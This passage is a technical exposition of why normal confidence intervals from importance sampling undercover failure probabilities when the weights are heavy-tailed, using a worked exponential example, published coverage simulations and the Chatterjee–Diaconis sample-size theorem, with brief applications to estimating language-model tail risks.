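# Confidence intervals and diagnostics for importance-sampling estimates of failure probabilities when the weights are heavy-tailed

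## Importance sampling for failure probabilities and the interval it usually reports

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution using draws from another. Engineers and statisticians use it mainly for rare events. They simulate a system under conditions that make the event common, then multiply each result by a weight that corrects for the change. Rubino and Tuffin (2009), in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation*, list typical uses such as lost packets in telecommunication networks, aircraft collisions, particles that penetrate a nuclear shield, and the ruin of an insurance company. More recently, researchers have applied the method to learned systems such as language models.

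A tester may need to estimate a failure rate near one in a million. Even a rate that low can matter. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produces about one harmful output daily.

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability μ is plain sampling, which means running the system n times under ordinary conditions and reporting the share of runs that failed. Each run is a Bernoulli trial with variance μ(1 − μ), so the standard error of the share, relative to μ, is about 1/√(nμ). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100/μ runs (Owen 2018, *Monte Carlo*), or 100 million runs if μ is one in a million. If each run takes a second on one machine, the test lasts a little over three years.

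If the failure rate μ is one in a million, a million runs have a 37% chance of containing no failure. In that case the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero, and the usual confidence interval collapses to the single point zero. Runs without a failure still support an upper bound on μ, because if μ were above roughly 3/n, n runs would contain no failure less than 5% of the time. For a failure rate of 1%, Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 trials without a failure meet this 5% standard. For a rate of one in a million, the same calculation requires about three million.

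"Ordinary conditions" also need a precise meaning. The operating distribution p is the distribution of inputs or scenarios that defines the failure probability, and a different p gives a different μ for the same system. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the right figure is 90.7%. Either tester could have reached it by weighting the pictures, which is a simple form of importance sampling. Dogs make up 42.9% of the real population but only 10% of the first tester's set, so the first tester would count each dog picture 4.29 times and, by the same calculation, each cat picture 0.63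 times.

### The estimator and its variance

The distribution from which the test cases actually come is the proposal, q. The weight of a case x is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The weighted failure Y equals w(x) if x is a failure and zero if it is not. The estimate of μ is the plain average of the weighted failures:

μ̂ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ)/n

This average is unbiased, and the proof takes two lines:

mean of Y under q = ∫ (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx, over all failures x

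= ∫ p(x) dx, over all failures x = μ.

The estimate is unbiased for every n, however poor the proposal q, provided only that q(x) is above zero wherever x is a failure that can occur under p. If q leaves out some kind of failure, the estimate converges to a number below μ, and more draws don't fix this. Unbiasedness describes the average over many repetitions of the whole experiment, and a tester normally runs only one.

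What separates a good proposal from a terrible one is the variance. The variance of μ̂ is σ²/n, where

σ² = ∫ p(x)²/q(x) dx − μ², over all failures x.

The integrand is large where q(x), its denominator, is small and p(x) is not. The best possible proposal is p restricted to the failures and rescaled, q(x) = p(x)/μ. Every weighted failure then equals μ, so a single draw gives the answer with no variance. But writing down this proposal requires μ, and as Rubino and Tuffin remark, simulation is unnecessary if μ is already known. In practice, testers look for a proposal close to the best one. Angell and colleagues make theirs by adding a vector to a language model's internal activations, which makes harmful answers more likely, and then search for the settings that keep the variance low. On their benchmarks, the estimates match those of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

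### The normal interval

The tester does not have σ² and has to estimate it from the same draws:

s² = ((Y₁ − μ̂)² + … + (Yₙ − μ̂)²)/(n − 1)

The normal interval with a stated confidence of 95% is then μ̂ ± 1.96 s/√n. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent draws is approximately normal if σ² is finite. This interval is standard output. OpenTURNS, a widely available reliability package, gives it with the importance-sampling estimate in its documentation, *Importance Simulation*. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) says that work on rare events usually produces a point estimate or an asymptotic confidence interval. An asymptotic interval has exactly its stated confidence only in the limit of infinitely many draws.

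Plain sampling can avoid the approximation because the number of failures in n runs has a binomial distribution, which gives exact intervals. In importance sampling, a weighted failure can take many values besides 0 and 1, so the binomial bounds no longer apply, as Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. The tester must then rely on s, but L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues warn in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* that for rare events the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the mean.

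### The self-normalised estimator

Much of the literature on weights concerns the self-normalised estimator, which divides the sum of the weighted failures by the sum of all the weights instead of by n. It is useful when p or q can be computed only up to an unknown constant, because the constant cancels. This situation is routine in Bayesian statistics and is the main setting of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), which develops one of the most popular diagnostics for weights.

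The denominator of the self-normalised estimate has to estimate the total probability under p, so q must reach every case that p can produce, including those where nothing goes wrong. If a proposal produces only failures, the two sums are identical and the estimate is 1 for every sample. According to Owen, even the best proposal for this estimator draws failures only half of the time, and his lower bound on the variance works out at about 4μ² per draw for small μ. A standard error of 10% of μ therefore requires at least 400 draws, whereas the variance of the ordinary estimator can be as low as zero. A tester who can compute both p and q in full has little reason to self-normalise.

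### Coverage and the upper bound

The coverage of an interval is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value, and undercoverage is coverage below the stated level. Bai and Lam (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, call a 95% interval valid if its coverage is at least 95%. They also ask that the width be small relative to μ, because the interval from 0 to 1 is always valid but uninformative.

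A safety claim needs only the upper end of the interval. "This system fails at most once in 100,000 runs" is false if μ is higher than that, while a lower μ only means the system is safer than claimed. The claim therefore needs a one-sided upper bound, a number U computed from the data that is at least μ in 95% of repeated experiments. Dietrich and colleagues define certification this way. Under the normal approximation, U = μ̂ + 1.645 s/√n.

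The side on which an interval misses therefore matters as much as how often it misses. A two-sided 95% interval whose misses split evenly has an upper end below the true failure probability in 2.5% of experiments. If all the misses are on the low side, this rises to 5%, even though the coverage is still 95%. Heavy-tailed weights make misses more frequent and shift them towards the low side.

### Heavy tails and the tail index

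Here, a distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a large value t falls like a power of t instead of exponentially. That power is −1/k, where the tail index k measures how heavy the tail is. Doubling t divides the probability by 16 when k = 1/4 and by 4 when k = 1/2. As k approaches 1, the divisor approaches 2.

The tail index determines which moments exist. The mean of Yᵐ is finite when m is below 1/k and infinite when m is above it. (At equality it is infinite for an exact power law.) For the normal interval this gives three cases:

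- With k below 1/4, the first four moments are finite. The variance exists, and so does the variance of its estimate s².
- With k between 1/4 and 1/2, the variance of Y is finite but s² has infinite variance. The central limit theorem still holds, with a very erratic estimate of the standard error.
- With k between 1/2 and 1, the mean is finite and the variance is not. The estimate still converges to μ as n grows, but s/√n no longer estimates anything, and the usual justification for the interval is gone.

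If k were above 1, the weights would have an infinite mean. The true k of correctly computed weights cannot exceed 1, because their mean under q is at most 1, but an estimate of k from a finite sample can. Weights with an upper bound cannot have a heavy tail. A defensive mixture, a proposal that draws a fixed fraction of its cases from p itself, is designed to impose such a bound.

### An example with exact answers

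In real problems μ and k are both unknown, so it is hard to tell whether an interval or a diagnostic has worked. A one-dimensional example avoids this problem. Suppose the severity X of a disturbance is exponential with rate 1 under the operating distribution, with density p(x) = e^(−x), and the system fails when X exceeds 13.8. The failure probability is μ = e^(−13.8), or 1.016 in a million.

The proposal draws X as 13.8 plus an exponential variable with rate λ, so q(x) = λe^(−λ(x − 13.8)) above 13.8 and zero below. Every draw is a failure, and Y is always equal to the weight. Write z = x − 13.8 for the excess over the threshold. Dividing p by q gives

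Y = (μ/λ) e^((λ − 1)z).

At λ = 1 the exponential factor disappears and every Y equals μ. This is the zero-variance proposal because exponential variables are memoryless, which means that among failures under p, the excess over 13.8 is also exponential with rate 1.

When λ is above 1, the weight grows with z. It exceeds t exactly when z exceeds ln(λt/μ)/(λ − 1), and since z is exponential with rate λ,

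P(Y > t) = (λt/μ)^(−λ/(λ − 1)), for t above μ/λ.

That is a Pareto distribution, an exact power law from its smallest value μ/λ upwards. Setting 1/k = λ/(λ − 1) gives the tail index

k = 1 − 1/λ.

The second moment of Y is μ²/(λ(2 − λ)) for λ below 2. Subtracting μ² and dividing by μ² gives the relative variance of a single draw:

σ²/μ² = (λ − 1)²/(λ(2 − λ)).

The variance is infinite for λ ≥ 2. Rubino and Tuffin use an exponential example of this kind, as do Vehtari and colleagues, and in both examples the variance becomes infinite once the proposal's rate passes twice the original rate.

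| λ | Average excess over 13.8 | Tail index k | Relative variance per draw | Draws for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | no heavy tail; Y at most 2μ | 0.33 | 34 |
| 1 | 1 | no tail; Y always μ | 0 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 34 |
| 1.75 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.29 | 129 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | infinite | none suffices |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | infinite | none suffices |

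Plain sampling would need about 98 million runs for the same 10%, so even a mediocre proposal saves many runs. The rows for λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5 have the same variance but very different tails. At λ = 0.5 the weighted failures are uniform between 0 and 2μ, so no single draw can change the average much. At λ = 1.5 they have no upper limit, and k is large enough that s² has infinite variance.

When λ is above 1, the proposal finds failures but places them too close to the boundary of normal operation. This is an easy mistake because the mildest failures are usually the easiest to provoke. With λ = 3, severities above 16.8 contribute 5% of the failure probability (e^(−3)), but only about one draw in 8,100 lands there (e^(−9)), so each such draw needs a very large weight to compensate for the missing ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same defect in proposals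 for language models. If a proposal gives too little probability to some harmful outputs, their weights can become extremely large even though harmful outputs as a whole turn up more often. The tester cannot detect this from the hit rate, because all 1,000 draws in a sample of that size are failures at λ = 3, just as they are at λ = 1. In 88% of such samples at λ = 3, no draw lies above 16.8.

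## How heavy-tailed weights make the normal interval miss

The normal interval fails when the sample contains too few of the rare cases that carry the largest weights. The average is then too low. The interval is also too short, because those cases would have raised the estimated standard error. We can calculate both effects exactly in the running example with λ = 4, which gives a tail index of k = 0.75, and n = 1,000 draws.

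### The part of the failure probability beyond the sample

Under the proposal, a draw has an excess above z with probability e^(−λz). The expected number of such draws among n is ne^(−λz), which falls to one at

z\* = ln(n)/λ = 6.91/4 = 1.73, or a severity of 15.53.

Under the operating distribution, a failure lies beyond this point with probability

e^(−z\*) = n^(−1/λ) = 1,000^(−1/4) = 0.178.

So 18% of the failure probability lies in a region where the tester gets one draw on average, and often none. At the same sample size, the share is 0.4% for λ = 1.25, 3% for λ = 2 and 10% for λ = 3. More draws reduce the share slowly. At λ = 4, reducing it to 1% takes 100⁴ draws, or 100 million, about as many as plain sampling needs for a 10% standard error.

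In *importance sampling with infinite variance*, the statistician Christian Robert, writing as Xi'an, gives a more extreme case. He drew from an exponential distribution with rate 1 to estimate the mean of an exponential distribution with rate 1/10. The true mean, 10, lay outside the range of his estimates, for the same reason as before. On average, 100,000 draws from the proposal include only one value above 11.5, but values above 11.5 contribute 68% of the true mean.

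### A typical bad run

At λ = 4, the probability that all 1,000 draws fall below z\* is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or 37%. In such a run every draw follows the proposal cut off at z\*, and the moments of Y come from the usual integrals with z\* as the upper limit. The mean is

μ(1 − n^(−1/λ))/(1 − 1/n) = 0.822μ/0.999 = 0.823μ.

The numerator is the part of the failure probability below the cut-off, and the denominator is the probability that a draw lands there. The second moment is

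μ²(n^(1 − 2/λ) − 1)/(λ(λ − 2)(1 − 1/n)) = μ²(31.6 − 1)/(8 × 0.999) = 3.83μ².

Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 3.15μ² and a standard deviation of 1.78μ. Dividing the standard deviation by √1,000 gives a reported standard error of about 0.056μ. The 95% interval runs from 0.71μ to 0.93μ, which excludes the true value, μ.

The tester reports 0.84 failures per million with an interval from 0.72 to 0.95, but the true figure is 1.016. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.93 per million, so a safety claim based on it would be false. Nothing in the output looks wrong, because the reported standard error is 7% of the estimate even though the true variance is infinite. Chatterjee and Diaconis have proved in general that a small estimated variance does not show that the sample is large enough.

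These are averages over all runs without a draw beyond z\*. The interval still covers μ in some of those runs and misses it in some runs with a draw beyond z\*, so 37% is only a rough estimate of how often the interval misses.

Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, uses the same shortfall to build a corrected test. Setting aside the largest observations leaves the rest with a mean below the true mean, and the gap depends only on the upper tail of the distribution.

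The normal interval can also miss when the draws miss a region that contributes to the failure probability, even if the weights have no power-law tail. Rubino and Tuffin simulated a system of four repairable components whose failure rates depend on a small parameter ε. Two routes lead to a breakdown, and each contributes about ε² to its probability. Their proposal makes further failures common once a component has failed, but it doesn't change the probabilities for the first failure, and one of the two routes begins with a first failure of probability ε. They used 10,000 draws for each value of ε.

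| ε | True value, about 2ε² | Estimate | 95% interval | Half-width relative to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.81 to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 11% |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.37 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.56 to 3.19 × 10⁻⁶ | 34% |
| 0.0002 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.48 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.58 to 11.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 76% |
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.995 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.980 to 1.010 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5% |

As ε falls to 0.0002, the sample contains fewer draws from the second route, and the interval widens as it should. At 0.0001 the sample contains no draws from that route, so the estimate drops to half the true value and the interval becomes the narrowest in the table.

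Even when the weights have an upper bound, the estimate can behave as if its variance were infinite if the bound is far above any weight in the sample. Vehtari and colleagues give an example of this with a normal target distribution and a Student t proposal. The weights are bounded for any number of dimensions, but in 1,024 dimensions the bound is about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any weight in a sample of 10,000.

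### Why low estimates come with short intervals

If a lucky draw produced an interval that was too high as often as a missing one produced an interval that was too low, the errors would at least fall on both sides. They do not, and a short piece of algebra shows why. Suppose one draw exceeds the average r of the other n − 1 draws by an amount D. Then

μ̂ = r + D/n, and s² = (squared deviations of the others from r)/(n − 1) + D²/n.

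The second equation implies that s/√n is at least D/n, so a single draw, however large, raises the estimate by at most one reported standard error. The lower end of the interval is 1.96 standard errors below the estimate, so it stays below r. The other draws usually average less than μ, and when they do, one enormous weight cannot put the whole interval above μ.

In the λ = 4 example, the median weight among draws beyond z\* is about 75μ, and about 4% of runs contain a weight above 500μ. The next table shows the effect of replacing one ordinary draw in the typical bad run with a large one.

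| Largest draw | Estimate | Reported standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none beyond z\* | 0.82μ | 0.056μ | 0.71μ to 0.93μ |
| 75μ | 0.90μ | 0.093μ | 0.71μ to 1.08μ |
| 500μ | 1.32μ | 0.50μ | 0.34μ to 2.31μ |

With a draw of 75μ, the estimate is 10% too low, and the interval covers μ only because it has become wider. With a draw of 500μ, the estimate is 32% too high, but the interval is so wide that it easily covers μ. Of the three cases, only the remaining one, also an underestimate, has a misleading interval.

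The estimator is still unbiased, and runs with no draw beyond z\* average 0.82μ, so the other 63% must average 1.10μ. Much of that excess comes from a few runs with very large weights. A single draw needs a weight of 178μ to raise a run from about 0.82μ to μ, and only 16% of the draws beyond z\* have weights that large.

When Y has a finite third moment, the covariance of the estimate μ̂ and the variance estimate s² equals the third central moment of Y divided by n. This covariance is zero for symmetric data and positive for data with a long right tail. At λ = 1.25, where k is only 0.2, the correlation between μ̂ and s² is 0.54 at n = 100 and hardly changes with n. The variance estimate is also very noisy at this sample size, with a standard deviation equal to 85% of the true variance, according to a standard formula quoted by L'Ecuyer and colleagues.

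### Finite variance and the skewness correction

For λ below 2, the coverage of the normal interval approaches 95% as n grows. How quickly it does so depends mainly on the skewness γ, the third central moment divided by σ³. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals*, sets out an expansion by Peter Hall that measures the error. Expansions of this kind, named after Edgeworth, correct the normal approximation in powers of 1/√n. For an upper bound μ̂ + zs/√n, the first correction is

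coverage ≈ stated level − γ(2z² + 1)φ(z)/(6√n),

where φ is the normal density. Positive skewness makes the upper bound too low too often.

At λ = 1.25 the calculation needs three moments. The general formula is

mean of Yᵐ = μᵐλ^(1 − m)/(λ − m(λ − 1)),

which gives a second moment of 1.067μ² and a third moment of 1.28μ³. The variance is then 0.067μ², and the third central moment is (1.28 − 3 × 1.067 + 2)μ³ = 0.08μ³. Dividing 0.08 by 0.067^1.5 (with unrounded values) gives a skewness of 4.65. For a 95% upper bound, z is 1.645 and φ(z) is 0.103. With n = 100, the correction is

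4.65 × 6.41 × 0.103/(6 × 10) = 0.051.

The bound covers μ in about 90% of runs instead of 95%, so it fails twice as often as stated. The next term in Hall's expansion, of order 1/n, lowers coverage by another 2.5 percentage points. The expansion is only approximate when the corrections are this large, but both terms reduce coverage.

Two-sided coverage hides part of the problem. The skewness term lowers the chance that the upper end is high enough and raises the chance that the lower end is low enough by the same amount, so it cancels from the total. The error that remains in a 95% interval is of order 1/n. Owen's corrected version of Hall's formula is

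1.96φ(1.96)(0.14κ − 2.16γ² − 3.42)/n,

where κ is the excess kurtosis, a fourth-moment measure of tail weight that is zero for normal data. Here κ is 70.8 and the formula gives a loss of 4.6 points, for a coverage of about 90%. Split by side, the interval lies entirely below μ in about 8.7% of runs and entirely above it in about 0.9%. A tester who relies on the upper end expects the first figure to be 2.5%.

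Testers who want to avoid this need far more draws than the variance suggests. At λ = 1.25, seven draws are enough for a true standard error of 10%. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, collects several rules for when the central limit theorem is accurate enough:

- A very common rule of thumb asks for 30 observations, whatever the distribution.
- Boos and Hughes-Oliver suggest at least (5.66γ)² observations for a two-sided coverage of 94% or more. At λ = 1.25 this is about 690 draws.
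- Hesterberg asks that each end of a 95% interval miss within a quarter of a percentage point of the nominal 2.5%. Exponential data, with a skewness of 2, then need 4,815 observations. The skewness formula puts the requirement at λ = 1.25 at about 25,000 draws.

These sample-size requirements can be large in ordinary data too. Kohavi and colleagues applied the Boos and Hughes-Oliver rule to highly skewed e-commerce data and calculated that they needed 114,000 observations.

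At λ = 1.5 the third moment becomes infinite, and the skewness rules no longer give any finite sample size. The interval is still valid asymptotically up to λ = 2, but convergence slows sharply. The Berry–Esseen theorem, which L'Ecuyer and colleagues state for the Student statistic (the error of the mean divided by its estimated standard error), bounds the error of the normal approximation by a multiple of 1/√n if the third moment is finite. If only moments up to order 2 + δ are finite, the bound is a multiple of n^(−δ/2). Müller proves that for k between 1/3 and 1/2 the error does shrink this slowly, no faster than n^(1 − 1/(2k)). At λ = 1.75 the exponent is −1/6, so halving the error takes 64 times as many draws, compared with four times as many when the third moment is finite.

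### Infinite variance and stable laws

When k is between 1/2 and 1, the generalised central limit theorem applies instead of the ordinary one. Vehtari and colleagues explain that the error μ̂ − μ then shrinks like n^(k − 1), and its rescaled distribution approaches a stable law, one of the possible limits of rescaled sums of independent draws. The normal distribution is also a stable law, but the one that applies here has a heavy right tail with the same index k as the weights.

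In the running example, n^(k − 1) equals n^(−1/λ), which is also the share of the failure probability beyond z\*. The error therefore shrinks at the same rate as this missing share. At λ = 4, halving the error takes 16 times as many draws.

The same rate appears in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), which studies prediction sets built from weighted data. When the weights have infinite variance, the safety margin these sets need shrinks at the slower stable rate, and a margin based on the normal distribution and the empirical variance is invalid.

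The stable law has mean zero but is skewed, and a draw from it is negative with probability exactly k. When k = 0.75 and n is large, about three runs in four therefore underestimate μ. Overestimates are rarer but can be much larger. At λ = 4 and n = 1,000, one run in a hundred gives an estimate above 2.4μ, according to an approximation that Vehtari and colleagues take from Zaliapin and co-authors.

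In a single long run, these large weights cause sudden jumps in the running average. Xi'an plotted 250 running averages together, each over 100,000 draws, for a proposal at the edge of infinite variance (equivalent to λ = 2). Several made huge jumps even after many draws. Before such a jump, the running average may seem to have settled.

The interval contains μ exactly when the Student statistic lies between −1.96 and 1.96, so its coverage depends on that statistic's distribution. *Weak convergence of self-normalized partial sums processes* (2012), drawing on results by Giné, Götze and Mason and by Chistyakov and Götze, states that the Student statistic has a proper limiting distribution exactly when the data belong to the domain of attraction of a stable law, meaning that their rescaled sums converge to that law. *Process convergence of self normalized sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2010)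 notes that the limit is normal only if the stable law is normal. For exact power-law weights, the limit is normal for k up to and including 1/2. For k above 1/2, the coverage converges to a value determined by a non-normal distribution, and increasing n does not bring it to 95%.

In a bad run, one with no draws beyond z\*, the estimate falls short of μ by about μn^(−1/λ) when n is large and λ is above 2. The reported standard error is about μn^(−1/λ)/√(λ(λ − 2)). Both shrink at the same rate as n grows, so at λ = 4 the estimate stays about √8, or 2.8, reported standard errors below μ. With a million draws instead of 1,000, the typical bad run gives an interval from 0.947μ to 0.990μ. This interval is much shorter and closer to μ, but it still misses μ, and the probability of a bad run is still 37%.

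### Coverage in published simulations

Müller simulated 20,000 samples for each of several distributions and recorded how often a nominal 5% t-test rejected the true mean. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the coverage of the corresponding 95% interval, which is slightly wider than the normal interval because it uses Student quantiles.

| Distribution | Coverage, n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
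| Normal | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| Student t with 3 degrees of freedom (k = 1/3, symmetric) | 95.3% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Lognormal | 90.0% | 91.8% | 94.1% |
| Pareto (k = 0.4) | 86.4% | 88.5% | 92.1% |
| 95% narrow normal, 5% lognormal | 81.2% | 84.6% | 90.4% |

The Pareto row also gives the coverage for the running example's weighted failures at λ = 1.67, because shifting or rescaling the data doesn't change coverage. At that λ, 80 draws give a true standard error of 10%, but even with 100 draws the interval misses more than twice as often as it should. Müller also found that at n = 50 the ordinary interval for Pareto data was on average 0.62 times as long as one with its critical value adjusted to give the right coverage.

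The Student t distribution has a heavy tail on each side and no third moment, but intervals computed from its samples cover the mean as often as they should. Heavy tails reduce coverage when the distribution is also asymmetric, as it is for weighted failures, which can be very large but never negative. The last row of the table is closest to a proposal that samples one kind of failure reliably and another only occasionally. Most of its data come from a narrow distribution, and a small share with a long right tail accounts for much of the variation. This row has the worst coverage in the table, although all the moments of its distribution are finite. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) also reports that the Student interval undercovered in a test on an asymmetric, heavy-tailed mixture.

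Peng (2004), in *Empirical-likelihood-based confidence interval for the mean with a heavy-tailed distribution*, extended the range to distributions with infinite variance. He drew 500 samples of 1,000 observations from each of twelve distributions, six Fréchet and six Burr, all with power-law right tails. The third column below gives the λ at which the running example has the same tail index.

| Power of t in the tail (1/k) | k | Equivalent λ | Normal interval, Fréchet | Normal interval, Burr |
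|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 2.2 | 0.45 | 1.83 | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 2 | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| 1.8 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3 | 78.2% | 78.4% |

With 500 samples, each figure has a standard error of one to two percentage points, so the first row is compatible with 95%. The decline in the rows below it is far too large to be noise. Coverage starts to fall before k = 1/2, where the variance becomes infinite, and falls faster beyond that point, without a sudden break. At k = 0.67, the interval misses the true value in more than one sample in five, over four times the stated 5%. At k = 0.75, the index of the λ = 4 example, *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) reports severe overconfidence in standard importance-sampling intervals.

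## Why the estimated variance cannot show that the sample is large enough

A tester who keeps drawing until the reported standard error falls below some tolerance may still stop too early, because the standard error can be small when the sample lacks the draws that would have raised it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, worked out how many draws the method needs. They also proved that no fixed tolerance on the estimated variance can show, for every problem, that the sample has reached that size.

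### How many draws a rare event needs

The required number depends on how far the proposal is from the failures as they occur in operation. Let p_F be the operating distribution conditioned on failure, with density p(x)/μ for failures and zero elsewhere. Let R = Y/μ be the weighted failure relative to its mean. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_F from the proposal q is the average of ln R over failures drawn from p_F:

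L = ∫ p_F(x) ln(p_F(x)/q(x)) dx, over all failures x.

L is zero when q equals p_F, the zero-variance proposal, and positive for any other q. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about exp(L) draws are necessary and sufficient for μ̂/μ to be close to 1, provided ln R does not vary much around its average.

Two proposals from the running example provide a check. With the zero-variance proposal, L is 0, so exp(L) is one draw. With plain sampling, q is the same as p, so R equals 1/μ for every failure and L is ln(1/μ) = 13.8. Then exp(L) is 1/μ, or about 985,000 draws, which is the average number needed to get the first failure.

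In full, the theorem has an upper and a lower half. Write P_F for probability under p_F. If n = exp(L + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

mean of |μ̂/μ − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2√P_F(ln R > L + t/2).

If n = exp(L − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(μ̂ ≥ (1 − δ)μ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P_F(ln R ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

The proof of the upper half truncates the weights at R = a, with a = exp(L + t/2). Since R has mean 1 under q, the truncated weights have a second moment of at most a. Their average over n draws therefore has a standard error of at most √(a/n), which is e^(−t/4). The discarded weights account for a share P_F(R > a) of the failure probability. This share enters the bound twice, because truncation changes both the estimate and the quantity it estimates. (The square root in the theorem comes from an inequality that covers averages of any function. For a failure probability, the share itself would do.)

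The lower half uses the cut-off a = exp(L − t/2). A variable with mean 1 exceeds a with probability at most 1/a, so the chance that any of the n draws exceeds a is at most n/a = e^(−t/2). If none does, the estimate uses only weights up to a, which account for a share P_F(R ≤ a) of the failure probability. When L is a typical value of ln R, this share is small, and the estimate is almost certainly far too low.

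The probabilities in both halves depend on how much ln R fluctuates. If its standard deviation under p_F is s, the required sample size lies roughly between exp(L − s) and exp(L + s), where the s in each exponent may be multiplied by a constant. In systems with many components, L often grows in proportion to the number of components, and s only in proportion to its square root. On a logarithmic scale, the range is then narrow compared with L, so the required sample size is close to a sharp threshold.

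The running example has no such threshold. There ln R = (λ − 1)z − ln λ, and the excess z is exponential with rate 1 under p_F, so

L = λ − 1 − ln λ, and s = λ − 1.

At λ = 4, L is 1.61 and exp(L) is only 5 draws, although even 1,000 draws usually leave out 18% of the failure probability. The fluctuation s is 3, almost twice L, and exp(L + 2s) is about 2,000. For n = 1,000, the upper half of the theorem guarantees only that the average error is at most 105% of μ. L is finite for every λ, so the theorem still applies when the variance is infinite, but it is imprecise for heavy-tailed weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis remark that they did not try to find error bounds that practitioners could use.

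When the weights are well behaved, exp(L) is a better guide. Suppose a tester wants the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and simulates a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The true probability is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Direct calculation gives L = 1.65, so exp(L) is about 5, and 510 draws give a standard error of 10%. Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same example, but a sign error in their use of Stirling's formula makes their figures wrong (a probability near 10⁻⁴⁵ and some 10²⁸ draws). The error does not affect the theorem.

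### The estimated variance falls below any tolerance

Computing L requires detailed knowledge of the failures, and a tester with that knowledge would hardly need to simulate. In practice, testers look at the estimated variance of the estimate, s²/n in the notation of the normal interval. Divide it by μ² and call the result v, so that √v is the reported standard error as a fraction of the true failure probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance τ, v falls below τ with probability at least 1 − 4τ at some sample size no larger than

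τ⁻² × 2^(1 + τ⁻³).

This limit does not depend on p, q or the kind of failure. But L has no upper bound, so the number of draws the estimate needs can be arbitrarily large. On some problems, a tester who stops when v is below τ will therefore probably stop long before the estimate is reasonably accurate.

The proof shows that every problem has a sample size at which large weights are likely to be absent. R has mean 1 under the proposal, and its mean equals the area under the curve P(R ≥ u) for u from 0 upwards. Divide the axis into the ranges 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, and take about τ⁻³ of them. Their areas add up to at most 1, so at least one range has an area of at most τ³. Somewhere in that range is a value u with P(R ≥ u) no larger than about 2τ³/u. Now take n = u/τ² draws:

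- The chance that any of them has R ≥ u is about n × 2τ³/u = 2τ (at most 3τ with rounding).
- If none does, every R is below τ²n. Then v, which is at most the sum of the R² divided by n², is at most τ² times the average R.
- The average R has mean 1, so it exceeds 1/τ with probability at most τ. Otherwise v is below τ.

The chances of failure add up to 4τ. The limit includes an enormous power of two because the quiet range may be the last of the τ⁻³ doublings.

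For τ = 0.1, the limit is about 2.14 × 10³⁰³ draws, and the guaranteed probability is 60%. A tolerance of 0.1 on v is already loose, since it allows a standard error of 32%. A standard error of 10% corresponds to τ = 0.01, for which the limit has more than 301,000 digits. A looser tolerance hardly helps, because at τ = 0.2 the limit is still 2 × 10³⁹ draws and the guaranteed probability is only 20%. The theorem gives no guarantee for τ ≥ 0.25.

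No tester will take that many draws, so the theorem gives no reason to distrust a particular run of 10,000. But it does rule out a general proof that a small estimated variance means the sample is large enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis call it a conceptual result and do not know whether the limit can be lowered to a reasonable number. They add that published results in defence of the variance criterion prove only the converse, that the estimated variance is small once the sample is large enough.

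Many testers use self-normalised versions of the variance estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect, but have not proved, that these have the same defect. They expect an estimate of L from the sampled weights to fail as well, because it is also an importance-sampling estimate and depends on the same missing draws. They propose the largest-weight share as an alternative.

### A binomial example

The problem also appears at ordinary sample sizes. In an example by Chatterjee and Diaconis, the proposal is the distribution of the number of successes in 100 trials with a success rate of 0.5, and the target is the same distribution with a success rate of 0.7. The quantity to estimate is the total probability under the target, which is 1, so the error of every estimate is known.

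The weight of a draw with x successes is 1.4^x × 0.6^(100 − x). A typical draw from the proposal has 50 successes and a weight of 0.00016. A draw with 70 successes, the centre of the target, has a weight of about 3,700. Counts of 70 or more make up 55% of the target, but only about one in 25,000 draws from the proposal has a count that high.

For this example,

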